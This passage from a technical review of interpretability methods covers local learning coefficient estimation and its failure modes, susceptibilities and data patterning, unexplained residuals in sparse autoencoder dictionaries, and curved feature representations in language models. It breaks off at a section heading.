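4. Compute $\hat\lambda = n\beta\,(\text{average loss} - \text{starting loss})$.

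Without localisation, this estimate is correct in the one-weight examples. For a loss of $w^2$, the average sampled loss is $1/(2n\beta)$, so the estimate is 1/2. For $w^4$, the average is $1/(4n\beta)$, so the estimate is 1/4.

The theory recommends a $\beta$ proportional to $1/\log n$. With $n=5{,}475$ and $\beta=1/\log n$, $n\beta$ is 636. A higher $n\beta$ picks up more of the weakly constrained directions but requires smaller sampler steps.

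The localisation strength $\gamma$ is harder to choose. With $n\beta=636$ and $\gamma=100$, a direction with loss $w^2$ contributes 0.46 to the estimate and one with loss $0.01w^2$ contributes 0.06, although by definition both should contribute 1/2. Lowering $\gamma$ to 1 raises the second contribution to 0.46, but it also lets the weights drift further, possibly into a region where the network computes something else.

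### What a failed run looks like

*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) tested samplers on deep linear networks, which multiply several matrices together with no nonlinear function between them. A single matrix could compute any function these networks compute, but like the two-weight model, they can compute the same function with many different weights. Other researchers had already worked out the networks' exact LLCs, so the samplers' estimates could be checked against them.

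The benchmark covered five samplers and networks of up to about 100 million parameters. Every sampler could get the average right at some step size, but at those step sizes a significant share of the plain SGLD runs diverged. Two adaptive versions, which rescale each weight's steps using its past gradients, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and gave less variable results. They were also better at ranking two networks correctly, which is usually what matters when tracking changes over training.

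Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer the version based on RMSProp, partly because its failures are easy to spot. When the step size is too large, the loss spikes and the estimate either far exceeds the maximum of $d/2$ or becomes NaN. In their test on an attention head in a small language model, plain SGLD could return a plausible but inaccurate estimate with no obvious warning.

The errors also depended on how much freedom the weights had. SGLD's estimates were too low at the solutions with the most freedom and accurate at more typical solutions, where the adaptive samplers' estimates were too high. Part of an apparent change in the coefficient during training could therefore be a change in the sampler's error. There is also no proof that these samplers work on deep linear networks, because existing convergence results assume that gradients grow more slowly than they do in these networks.

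Large language models bring further problems. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) applied standard SGLD settings to Pythia-1B, sampling either one component or the whole model at four checkpoints. With the smaller of the two step sizes tested, the weights typically ended up about three times their typical size away from their starting values. No run ended with predictions close to the original model's.

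At least 21 of the 24 estimates were negative at this step size, although a true LLC can't be negative. Estimates can fall below zero when the checkpoint isn't at a minimum of the loss on the chosen data, because sampling then also trains the model a little. Suppose the loss is $\frac12(w-0.2)^2$ and the checkpoint is at 0. With $n\beta=100$ and no localisation, the noise adds 0.5 to the estimate, but moving towards the minimum subtracts 2, giving −1.5.

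A sweep with a much weaker pull towards low loss failed less obviously. At the last checkpoint, sampling the whole model raised its loss on closing brackets from 1.4 to 10.6, about what it would get by giving every token the same probability. The sampled loss was similarly high at most other checkpoints, so subtracting each checkpoint's original loss produced estimates that looked much like the loss curve upside down, with a correlation of −0.99 between the estimates and the original loss. An analyst could easily mistake such a curve for independent evidence about the model's structure.

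Besides the final estimate, an analyst should record the sampled loss, how far the weights moved and how much the predictions changed. Increasing the localisation strength $\gamma$ doesn't solve the problem in Pythia-1B, because Ji and colleagues needed a value of about 700,000 to keep the weights close enough, and at that value the loss gradient had almost no effect on the samples.

### Two solutions with the same loss

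Singular learning theory also predicts which solution a Bayesian learner will prefer. Such a learner spreads probability over all weight settings according to how well they fit the data. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, give the odds between the regions around two solutions, A and B, as approximately

$$\log\frac{p(A)}{p(B)} \approx n(L_B-L_A) + (\lambda_B-\lambda_A)\log n$$

Suppose that solution A has an LLC of 10 and solution B has an LLC of 12. If their losses are equal, then with 10,000 examples the formula favours A by 100 million to one. If B's loss is lower by 0.002, the result depends on the number of examples. With 1,000 examples, A's lower LLC contributes 13.8 in its favour and B's lower loss contributes only 2, so A is favoured. With 10,000 examples, A's advantage grows to 18.4 but B's grows to 20, so B is favoured. A Bayesian learner can therefore start with a simple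 solution and switch to a more complex and accurate one as the number of examples grows, which is how the theory explains why learning happens in stages.

Developers train networks by gradient descent, however, and no one has proved that gradient descent finds the solutions a Bayesian learner would prefer. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that this is a hypothesis, with some theoretical and experimental support. The $n$ in the formula also counts examples, while a training curve is plotted against steps. Predictions about which solution training will find depend on the hypothesis, but the LLC doesn't, because it describes the shape of the loss around a given set of weights.

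Models can reach the same training loss with different solutions. Li and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to judge whether a sequence of parentheses is correctly nested, but left out all sequences that have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in a wrong order, such as "))((". A model can then get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. Across random seeds, some models learned one rule and some learned the other.

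Both rules give the same training loss, so the loss curve doesn't show which one a model learned. Analysing the finished model's activations on the training sequences could also miss the difference, because the two rules agree on all of them. Testing the model on the left-out sequences would immediately show which rule it learned, but an analyst would have to think of doing so. A difference in LLC could indicate that two models with equal loss are structured differently, but it wouldn't show how.

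### Stages and individual components

Hoogland and colleagues (2025) tracked the LLC through the training of small transformers and found that its changes marked successive stages of learning. One of the transformers was an attention-only language model with 3 million parameters and two layers of eight heads each, trained for 50,000 steps on part of the Pile. Several later studies used the same model, so most of the detailed evidence about the LLC in language models comes from a very small network.

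A change in the whole model's LLC doesn't tell us which mechanism changed. The LLC can also stay the same if one part of the network becomes simpler while another becomes more complex. George Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore used refined LLCs. In the weight-refined version, the sampler varies only the weights of one component, such as an attention head. In the data-refined version, the analyst measures the loss on one kind of text. In models whose mechanisms were already known, the weight-refined LLC distinguished attention heads with different roles.

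The refined LLCs of a model's parts don't necessarily add up to the LLC of the whole model. If two weights $u$ and $v$ have the loss $(u+v)^2$, each has an LLC of 1/2 when the other is frozen, but their joint LLC is also 1/2 because the loss depends only on their sum.

Backup mechanisms can cause the opposite error. Suppose the output is $a+b-ab$, with $a$ and $b$ both equal to 1. The output stays at 1 if either weight changes alone, so each weight has an LLC of 0. Their joint LLC is 1/2, because changing both weights can change the output. For example, the output falls to 0 if both become 0. If two attention heads back each other up in this way, an analyst who measured their LLCs separately, or switched them off one at a time, would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

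### Susceptibilities

A refined LLC shows how tightly the data constrain a component but not which data are responsible. Baker and colleagues (2025) introduced susceptibilities to connect the two. The susceptibility of component $C$ to a token $x$ in its context is

$$\chi_x^C = -\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi_C,\; \ell_x - L\big)$$

where $\phi_C$ is the rise in the overall loss $L$ when only that component's weights vary, and $\ell_x$ is the loss on the token. Bayesian influence functions also use a covariance over sampled weights, but they compare the losses on two texts.

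Suppose three sampled settings of a head raise the overall loss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the loss on some token exceeds the overall loss by 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. The covariance is 0.013, so the susceptibility is −0.013. The settings that raise the overall loss the most also have the largest excess loss on this token. Giving the token more weight in the data would make those settings less likely, which would lower the average rise in loss. A positive susceptibility means that more weight on the token would increase that average.

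Baker and colleagues calculated susceptibilities for the 16 heads of the 3-million-parameter model and used principal component analysis to find the main patterns across heads and tokens. The second principal component linked the induction heads, and the earlier heads they depend on, with repeated phrases in the text. In one biology abstract, it highlighted rare technical terms only from their second appearance onwards. Nobody had to label any text as repetitive beforehand. The component contrasts repeated phrases with word endings, and the induction circuit with the rest of the model, so it isn't a clean detector of repetition.

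Susceptibilities also partly agree with feature extraction. Gordon and colleagues (2026) grouped tokens by their susceptibilities in Pythia-14M, and half of the groups matched sparse autoencoder features from Pythia-70M.

### Choosing data to produce a structure

If susceptibilities predict how a change in the data will affect a model's structure, then researchers can work backwards from the structure they want. Wang and Murfet call this patterning. They put the susceptibilities in a matrix $\chi$, with a row for each structural measurement and a column for each piece of data, and compute

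$$dh = \chi^{\dagger}\, d\mu$$

Here $d\mu$ is the desired change in the measurements, and the pseudoinverse $\chi^\dagger$ gives the smallest change $dh$ in the data weights that should produce it.

They first targeted the induction circuit, which under the formula meant reweighting tokens according to their scores on the second principal component. They retrained the small language model with the most strongly scoring repeated-phrase tokens at 0, 1, 2 or 4 times their usual weight, using four seeds for each. Almost no induction heads formed at a weight of 0, and they formed earlier than usual at 2 and 4. Models with normal weights typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three.

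This shows the susceptibilities identified data that the circuit needs. It's a fairly easy test, though, because a plain text search for repeated phrases might pick out many of the same tokens.

The parentheses task was a harder test, because Wang and Murfet wanted to control which of two equally accurate rules a model would learn. They measured susceptibilities in 30 trained models and found two kinds of sequences that stood out for affecting the two solutions' LLCs differently. "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for an extra pair of closing parentheses at the end, and adding more of them should raise the LLC of the nesting rule. "Almost equal" sequences have nearly equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but are mostly in the wrong order, and adding more of them should raise the LLC of the counting rule. Both rules reject all of these sequences, so adding them doesn't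 directly indicate which rule the model should use.

They then trained 100 models on each version of the data. The last column shows accuracy on the left-out sequences, which is near 1 for a model that checks nesting and near 0 for one that only counts.

| Training data | Measured change in LLC | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" sequences | Rose for nesting, barely changed for counting | 0.004 |
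| More "almost equal" sequences | Fell for both, much more for nesting | 0.497 |

Adding "almost nested" sequences worked as predicted, and all 100 models learned to count. Adding "almost equal" sequences made nesting more common, as intended, but the LLC of the counting rule fell when it should have risen. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a method that assumes very small changes. The intended outcome was therefore partly due to something the method didn't predict. Anyone using patterning would need to retrain and test the models before relying on the method.

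Even so, this is some of the best evidence that the LLC is relevant to gradient descent. The researchers changed the data to alter the balance between two LLCs, and the models that ordinary training produced changed in the direction the theory predicts.

### Comparing the geometry with a known circuit in Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues describe their study as the first to test LLC estimates against an independently identified mechanism in a pretrained language model. They studied how Pythia-1B completes nested brackets of four types. After "( [ ]", for example, the right closing bracket is ")". The final model gave the right closing bracket 59.5 per cent of the time. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually also legal at that point. Among the four closing brackets alone, the model ranked the right one first in 86 per cent of cases.

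They identified the circuit using interventions, probes and attention patterns, without any LLC estimates. It has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and MLPs, arranged in five stages:

1. Encode each bracket.
2. Update a record of which brackets are still open.
3. Read off the type of bracket that has to close next.
4. Convert it to a closing bracket.
5. Shape the final prediction.

Removing the record of open brackets from the components that write it lowered accuracy on new sequences from 61.4 to 14.8 per cent. Removing equally large random sets of directions left accuracy between 58.4 and 62.6 per cent.

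Ji and colleagues then estimated an LLC for each of the 144 components. To avoid the failures described above, they limited how far the weights could move. They also measured loss by how much the predictions differed from the checkpoint's own, which makes the checkpoint an exact minimum of the loss. They compared each component's LLC with the effect of setting its output to zero. The table gives the rank correlations at the final checkpoint.

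| Components | Artificial bracket sequences | Brackets in natural text |
|---|---|---|
| All 144 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Attention heads only | 0.51 | −0.18 |
| All 144, alternative scaling | 0.86 | 0.56 |

Among the 16 MLPs alone, the correlation on artificial sequences was 0.80. The low figures for natural text are less certain because they are based on only 177 closing brackets, and the researchers had not identified a circuit for natural text.

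The alternative scaling moves every weight by the same absolute amount instead of in proportion to the typical size of the weights in its matrix, and it also changes the overall size of the movement. The choice of scaling alone can raise the agreement between geometry and mechanism from 0.16 to 0.56, so none of these figures is the single right measure of that agreement.

The LLC estimates also contained almost no information beyond ordinary curvature. On the artificial sequences, they had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the Fisher trace, which is the total curvature of the loss over a component's weights. An analyst could calculate the Fisher trace and skip the sampling. In theory, a stronger pull towards low loss should make the estimate count constrained directions instead of adding up their curvatures. But in Pythia-1B this count never levelled off. It grew by a factor of about four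 to eight each time the researchers made the pull ten times stronger, so there was no clear number of constrained directions to report.

Changes over training gave a similar result. Ji and colleagues measured the Fisher trace of every component at all 154 checkpoints and compared its changes with changes in the effect of removing that component. After controlling for the model's loss, weight size and training step, they found a median rank correlation of 0.51. The correlation was still 0.50 when they replaced each component's own removal effects with the median across all components. Most of the agreement therefore comes from a trend that the whole model shares, and this trend doesn't show when a particular mechanism formed.

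The count of constrained directions was more specific to each component. Its changes correlated at 0.40 with the component's own removal effects and at 0.13 with the median. But the first correlation was only 0.09 for the 26 components inside the circuit, compared with 0.47 for the 118 outside it. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component can become more important by using the same directions more strongly, which leaves the count unchanged.

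Another measure, the curvature of the loss as a component's output is scaled slightly up or down, did track individual components very closely, with a correlation of 0.97. The agreement isn't surprising, because this scaling is close to a mild version of switching the component off, but scaling doesn't require choosing a replacement value.

The problem of backup mechanisms also occurs in a real model, among the eight attention heads in the first layer. Removing all eight together did far more damage than the total from removing each one alone. Over training, the sum of their Fisher traces correlated with the sum of the individual effects (0.71) but barely with the joint effect (0.03). To determine when the group became important, one would have to test the heads together.

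## Measuring what a learned dictionary leaves unexplained

A learned dictionary only approximates the activations it describes. Analysts usually name the entries that fire and ignore the remainder, or residual:

$$e = h - \hat h$$

Here $h$ is the activation and $\hat h$ is the dictionary's reconstruction of it. (Despite the name, this has nothing to do with the residual stream.) An audit of the dictionary finds out how large the residual is, how much the model relies on it and what it contains:

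1. Save activations and reconstructions on text that the dictionary did not see in training, and compute the unexplained variance.
2. Run the model with the reconstruction in place of the activation, and measure the rise in loss.
3. Try to predict the residual from the activation with a linear map.
4. Change the dictionary in ways that should shrink the residual under one explanation but not under the others.

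### Unexplained variance

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the reconstruction error with how much the activations vary around their mean $\bar h$:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

If the average squared error is 10 and the activations have a total variance of 50, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 0.2, so the dictionary explains 80 per cent of the variance.

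The FVU can be very misleading when the activations vary mostly along one direction. Many language models produce massive activations, which are huge values in a few dimensions at a few token positions. If 99 per cent of the variance lies along one direction, a dictionary that reconstructs that direction perfectly but misses 40 per cent of the remaining variance has an FVU of only 0.4 per cent.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found a more extreme case in Qwen 2.5 7B. Their dictionaries explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but missed 33 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction. They recommend reporting the FVU with that direction removed. Removing it roughly doubles the FVU of the public Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries and multiplies that of Qwen Scope by about 99. However, Qwen Scope's developers had left extreme activations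 out of training, and when the evaluation left out similar activations too, the FVU was almost the same with or without the dominant direction.

The dominant direction also distorts rankings of features by importance. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan found that of the 50 entries whose removal hurt the model most, on average 47 had no close match in a dictionary trained from another random start. For 50 entries chosen at random, the figure was about 27. Training can reconstruct one large direction from many different combinations of entries, and removing one entry from any of these combinations hurts the model a lot. Excluding entries that partly align with the dominant direction from the ranking removed most of the problem, and an analyst can do this with an existing dictionary.

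### Putting the reconstruction back

Unexplained variance doesn't show how much the model uses the missing part. The usual measure of that is loss recovered:

$$1-\frac{L_{\text{reconstruction}}-L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{original}}}$$

$L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss after setting the activation to zero. If the original loss is 2.5, the reconstruction gives 2.7 and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is 12.5, the loss recovered is 98 per cent. Replacing the activation with its average instead might give a loss of 6.5, and with that baseline the same dictionary scores 95 per cent. It is safer to report the 0.2 rise in loss directly, or to convert it into pretraining compute recovered, as Bushnaq and colleagues did for their decomposition.

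Measuring how much reconstructions hurt a model also requires a control. Gurnee (2024) found that replacing activations with their reconstructions hurt a model more than random changes of the same size did. Later studies found that this difference disappeared when the random changes pointed from one real activation towards another. Models seem to be less sensitive to changes in arbitrary directions, so such changes are a poor control.

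A small share of the variance can have a large effect on behaviour. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review, describes an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues split each concept's activation vector into two parts. One part, built from directions that affect which words the model is likely to produce, typically held 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. When they replaced this part with the same part of another concept's vector, the other concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials. When they replaced the rest of the vector instead, this happened in only 5 per cent. The experiment used proprietary models, and Shi and colleagues found no replication.

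A dictionary can also have many entries for a direction that has little effect on the model's output. Braun and colleagues (2024) found a dictionary with 593 entries for the highest-variance direction at one point in a model, but changing that direction after the first token had no effect on the output.

### Splitting the residual in two

In October 2024, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the residual itself. They fitted the linear map $B$ that best predicts it from the original activation:

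$$B^*=\arg\min_B\;\mathbb{E}\lVert Bh-e\rVert^2$$

They then added this prediction to the reconstruction and measured what was still missing:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}}=1-R^2\big(h,\;\hat h+B^*h\big)$$

$R^2$ is the share of variance explained. If a dictionary explains 80 per cent of the variance and adding the linear prediction raises this to 90 per cent, the residual falls from 20 to 10 per cent of the variance. Half of the original residual is therefore linearly predictable, and Engels and colleagues call the other half nonlinear error.

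They applied this to public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, fitting each map on 150,000 activations and testing it on another 97,000. The maps predicted between 15 and 72 per cent of the residual, depending on the dictionary. A separate linear prediction of the residual's squared length explained 70 to 95 per cent of its variation.

Larger dictionaries had smaller residuals, but nearly all of the reduction was in the linear part. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the nonlinear part stayed about the same over a wide range of dictionary sizes when the number of active entries per token was fixed. At the other layers tested, it fell somewhat. The tokens with large errors were also mostly the same for larger and smaller dictionaries.

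For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, they fitted the total FVU as

$$0.186 + 2.708\,m^{-0.317}$$

where $m$ is the number of entries. The formula gives about 31 per cent unexplained with 16,000 entries and 22 per cent with a million. It never falls below 18.6 per cent, but that floor is an extrapolation beyond the dictionaries they measured and applies only to this kind of dictionary.

New sparse autoencoders trained on each part left 54 per cent of the linear part and 59 per cent of the nonlinear part unexplained, and the features learned from the linear part were slightly easier to describe. But each part affected the model's loss roughly in proportion to its size, so an analyst can't dismiss the nonlinear part as harmless noise.

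### Why linear predictability is weak evidence for missing features

If a dictionary has no entry for a feature, and that feature's direction is perpendicular to all the others, a linear map can recover the missing part exactly. This is why Engels and colleagues suspected that the linearly predictable part of the residual contains many features the dictionary hasn't learned. But a residual can be linearly predictable even when no feature is missing. For example, a dictionary that returns every activation at 90 per cent of its correct size leaves $e=0.1h$, which a linear map predicts perfectly. Engels and colleagues checked for this shrinkage and found that it explained only part of their result. They couldn't rule out a dense component, one present at almost every token, which can be just as predictable.

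A missing feature can also produce nonlinear error. In the earlier example of three features packed into two dimensions, suppose the features vary independently and by equal amounts. If the dictionary handles two of them perfectly but has no entry for the third, a linear map can predict only two-thirds of the residual's variance, because the other two features interfere with reading the third feature. The other one-third looks nonlinear, even though the dictionary's only fault is the missing entry.

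Shi and colleagues point out that Engels and colleagues computed their reported percentages by averaging $R^2$ over the activation's coordinates, giving each the same weight. This average can differ from the share of total variance that the map explains. If one coordinate has a residual variance of 9 and an $R^2$ of 0.9, and another has a residual variance of 1 and an $R^2$ of 0.1, the average is 0.5, but the map explains 8.2 of the total variance of 10, or 82 per cent.

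Engels and colleagues tested their interpretation on artificial activations with known amounts of added noise. Their estimates tracked the noise closely when they built the activations from a real dictionary's output, but the method failed even without noise when they used random directions instead. The split is useful for comparing dictionaries, but showing that features are missing still requires finding them.

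### Dictionaries for one subject

One way to look for missing features is to train a dictionary on a narrower subject. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models on 195,000 medical questions and answers. The medical dictionaries explained about 15 to 20 per cent more variance than the general-purpose Gemma Scope dictionaries, and less of the residual was linearly predictable. Many of their entries matched specific medical ideas, such as infectious mononucleosis, while a general dictionary's entries on the same subject included one for the word "often".

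This is better evidence that general dictionaries miss learnable features, because the researchers found some of the missing features. O'Neill and colleagues also conclude that a dictionary of reasonable size can learn every feature needed for a subject. Their results don't show this, since a substantial nonlinear part remained. Text with one subject and a uniform format is also easier to reconstruct, which may explain some of the improvement.

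### Different quantities called dark matter

Researchers often call the residual "dark matter", but they use the term for several measurements that can't be compared with each other. The table gives the published figures that Shi and colleagues collected.

| Model | Quantity | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Activation variance explained in a middle layer | At least 65% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Activation variance unexplained by an unlimited dictionary (extrapolated) | 18.6% |
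| An 18-layer test model | Influence that passes through error nodes | 39% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Prompts for which researchers found the explanation satisfying | About 25% |

Only the first two rows measure activation variance. The last is the researchers' own judgement, which they said was hard to quantify precisely.

### Error nodes

An attribution graph shows how the active features on one prompt influence one another and the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) builds these graphs from the cross-layer transcoder models described earlier. Each graph has an error node at every layer and token position, which is the correction the transcoder model needs there to match the original model on that prompt. If an MLP raises the logit of "Warsaw" by 3 and the transcoder features account for only 2, an error node supplies the other 1.

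The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* calculates the direct effect of every error node on later features and on the output, as it does for features and input tokens. But it doesn't calculate what affected the error nodes, so any path traced backwards stops when it reaches one. And because the error nodes make the graph match the model's output, the match isn't evidence that the features explain that output.

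In the 18-layer model, 61 per cent of the input's influence on the output passed only through features, and 39 per cent passed through at least one error node. With separate transcoders for each layer and the same total number of features, the share that passed only through features was 37 per cent.

Most of this improvement probably came from shorter paths. The average share of a node's input that came from features and tokens was similar, at 78 per cent for separate transcoders and 80 per cent for cross-layer ones, but the average path shrank from 3.7 steps to 2.3. If each step had a 78 per cent chance of avoiding an error node, a path of 3.7 steps would avoid them all about 40 per cent of the time. With an 80 per cent chance per step, a path of 2.3 steps would do so about 60 per cent of the time. These estimates are close to the reported 37 and 61 per cent, although they treat the steps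 as independent.

An analyst can measure how much a circuit depends on its error nodes by removing them. Marks and colleagues (2025) did this with circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. Removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely disrupted the model, while removing those for attention and MLP outputs did less damage.

### Five explanations and how to test them

**The dictionary may be too small.** If so, adding entries while keeping the number of active ones fixed should shrink the residual, and the new entries should respond to properties that the old ones missed. Leask and colleagues (2025) took all the entries in a larger dictionary that had no close match in a smaller one and added them to the smaller one, which reduced its error by about 10 per cent. A growing number of entries is not enough evidence, because it may only reflect feature splitting. In Gemma's middle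 layers, the nonlinear part of the error stays roughly constant as the dictionary grows, which suggests that size isn't the whole explanation there.

Some of the error may come from poor training. To check the encoder, the analyst can keep the dictionary's directions and search for a better combination of them for each activation, with the same number active. When Engels and colleagues did this, the total FVU fell by only 3 to 5 per cent and the nonlinear part barely changed. The encoder was therefore not the main problem, but the directions could still be poor. Testing them requires retraining the dictionary with other settings or other text. Kissane and colleagues (2024), for example, found features for refusing requests in dictionaries trained on chats, but not in dictionaries trained on pretraining text.

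**Some features are dense.** *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) counts a dictionary entry as dense if it fires on more than a tenth of tokens. Sparse training discourages such entries because each one counts toward the small number of entries that can be active on every token where it fires. The test is to add a few always-available directions outside the sparse code and compare the result with a dictionary that has the same total number of active values.

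Delisle and Tan did this for a single direction, removing the dominant one before training and adding it back afterwards. In Qwen 2.5 7B, this cut the FVU outside that direction by 34 per cent, and nearly all of the reduction remained when they allowed one fewer sparse entry to compensate. In the other models the reduction was under 5 per cent, so one dense direction explains little of the residual there.

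The dense part could also be noise with no useful structure. In a control by Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, enlarging a dictionary barely improved its reconstruction of random noise. Based on their fitted exponents, a dictionary with 16 times as many entries would reduce the size-dependent part of the error by about 10 per cent for noise, but by half for GPT-2's activations. Showing that a dense component is a feature would still require an intervention.

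**The representation is curved.** A dictionary can approximate a circle with many entries that each cover a short arc. If only one fires at a time, 12 evenly spaced directions leave at most 6.7 per cent of the squared length unexplained, and 24 leave at most 1.7 per cent. Curvature therefore slows improvement but doesn't by itself keep the error above a fixed level. Researchers can test for curvature by choosing a property such as the date, checking whether the residual changes smoothly with it, and fitting a curve or a small subspace to the residual. The fit should reduce the error on new examples more than a comparable number of extra dictionary entries would. The next section covers the evidence for curved representations.

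A dictionary for one layer may capture only part of a computation that spans several layers. If so, the outputs of dictionaries for earlier layers should help predict its residual. On the one dictionary that Engels and colleagues tested, those outputs predicted 6 to 10 per cent of the whole residual and 4 to 14 per cent of the nonlinear part. Shi and colleagues add that a feature can be spread over several layers and still be easy to reconstruct at each of them.

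The same residual can have more than one explanation, and some of the tests overlap. A larger dictionary also approximates curves better, and an always-available direction can capture a feature that the sparse code missed. An analyst should therefore compare the changes on the same text with the same number of active values, then check whether combining them helps further.

### What a list of well-labelled features hides

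A feature's label can be accurate even when the dictionary misses most of the computation. Claude 3 Sonnet can name all the London boroughs, but a dictionary with 34 million entries had features for only about 60 per cent of them. Someone searching for one of the others would find nothing and might wrongly conclude that the model lacks that information. Similarly, an auditor who finds no feature for deception can't conclude that the model has no representation of it.

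A list of features should come with a measurement of how much of the behaviour it accounts for. Suppose the logit of "Warsaw" minus the logit of "Paris" is 6 after "The capital of Poland is" and −6 after "The capital of France is". At one layer, the analyst keeps the listed features at their values from the Poland prompt and takes everything else, including the residual, from the France prompt. If the logit difference is then −3, the listed features recover 3 of the 12 points between the two prompts, or a quarter. The other three-quarters depends on unlisted features, the residual, or their interaction with the listed features.

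## Finding representations that are curved or span several dimensions

When researchers call a representation nonlinear, they can mean any of three things:

- The feature needs several dimensions, so no single direction captures it.
- The feature's values lie along a curve.
- The activations contain the information, but no linear readout recovers it.

A curve needs at least two dimensions, but otherwise each of these properties can hold without the others. For example, a linear probe can read a value that varies along a curve, just as a vertical ruler can measure the height of every step on a spiral staircase.

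### Days of the week on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, asked when a feature needs several dimensions. Latitude and longitude together take two dimensions, but an analyst can treat them as two separate features. The paper calls a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or are never active together. A circle meets neither condition. On a unit circle, for example, the coordinates are dependent, since the vertical one must be 0 when the horizontal one is 1, and must be 1 or −1 when the horizontal one is 0.

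Real activations rarely satisfy such a definition exactly, so the researchers used two scores. One is the lowest mutual information between the two axes over all rotations. The other is the largest share of active points that any projection places near zero. They grouped the dictionary entries of GPT-2's sparse autoencoders into 1,000 clusters by the similarity of their directions, rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time, and ranked the results by these scores. The clusters for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century formed circles and ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. The researchers couldn't explain why they found so few other clusters that made sense.

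They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly. At the token for the starting day, they moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. The model therefore reads the starting day from the circle. But having a circle isn't enough to do the arithmetic, since GPT-2 has one too and got only 8 of the 49 right.

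A feature can also need several dimensions without forming a smooth curve. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences from a random process with hidden states. To predict such a sequence well, a model has to track how probable each hidden state is. With three hidden states, the probabilities sum to 1, so representing them takes two dimensions. For one such process, theory predicts that the probabilities form a fractal in those two dimensions, and a linear projection of the residual stream showed nearly the same fractal. The experiment used a toy process, so it doesn't show that large language models represent beliefs about ordinary text in this way.

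### Character counts on a curve

Many documents have a fixed line width, so a model that predicts their text also has to predict the line breaks. Its input consists only of tokens, so it must count the characters since the last line break, compare the count with the width of earlier lines and check whether the next word fits. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic first published in October 2025, explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

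The team averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and applied principal component analysis. Six components held 95 per cent of the variance, and in the first three the averages followed a twisting curve that resembles a helix. A linear probe after layer 1 also predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, so an analyst who used only the probe could easily conclude that the model stores the count along one direction.

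Removing this six-dimensional subspace substantially worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the average for the true count with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line.

The curve makes it possible to compare the count with the line width. If the count $i$ and the width $k$ were just lengths along two directions, the dot product that an attention head uses to compare them would be proportional to $ik$, which keeps growing and has no special value near the end of a line. On a circle, a head can rotate one of the two vectors by a fixed amount:

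$$\begin{pmatrix}\cos \omega i\\ \sin \omega i\end{pmatrix}\cdot\begin{pmatrix}\cos \omega(k-\delta)\\ \sin \omega(k-\delta)\end{pmatrix}=\cos \omega(k-i-\delta)$$

Within one turn of the circle, this is largest when $\delta$ characters remain. The model's real curve is more complicated, but Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do essentially this. In the residual stream, the directions for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After one head applies its query and key matrices, the similarity is close to 1 when the count is slightly below the width. Several heads use different offsets, and together they estimate the remaining space more precisely than any one of them could.

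A curved representation also keeps 150 counts far enough apart without the very long vectors a straight line would need, or the 150 dimensions it would take to give each count its own direction.

### Sequences stored by magnitude

A linear readout works in both the weekday and character-count examples, but *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Potts and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where it doesn't. The networks in this study read one token at a time, kept everything they had read in a single vector, and were trained to memorise and repeat a sequence. The smallest networks, with vectors of 48 or 64 numbers, stored the token at each position at a different magnitude instead of in a different direction.

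This works roughly like writing the digits 3, 7 and 2 as the number 3.72. To recover the second digit, you have to subtract the first and scale up what is left. If the digits are random, the best linear readout of such a number explains only about 1 per cent of the second digit's variance, because the number depends mostly on the first digit. Networks whose vectors had 128 or more numbers had enough room to store each position in its own linear subspace. Language models have much larger vectors, so this result shows that such codes can arise in training but is only weak evidence that language models use them.

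A linear probe can also fail when every feature has a straight direction, so a failed probe is not enough evidence of curvature. Shi and colleagues describe two rarely active features that share one dimension. Suppose the network stores $h=f_1-f_2$. If only one feature is active at a time, setting negative values of $h$ to zero recovers $f_1$ exactly, and doing the same to $-h$ recovers $f_2$. But if the two features vary independently and by equal amounts, the best linear probe explains only half the variance of each.

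### How a dictionary breaks up a circle

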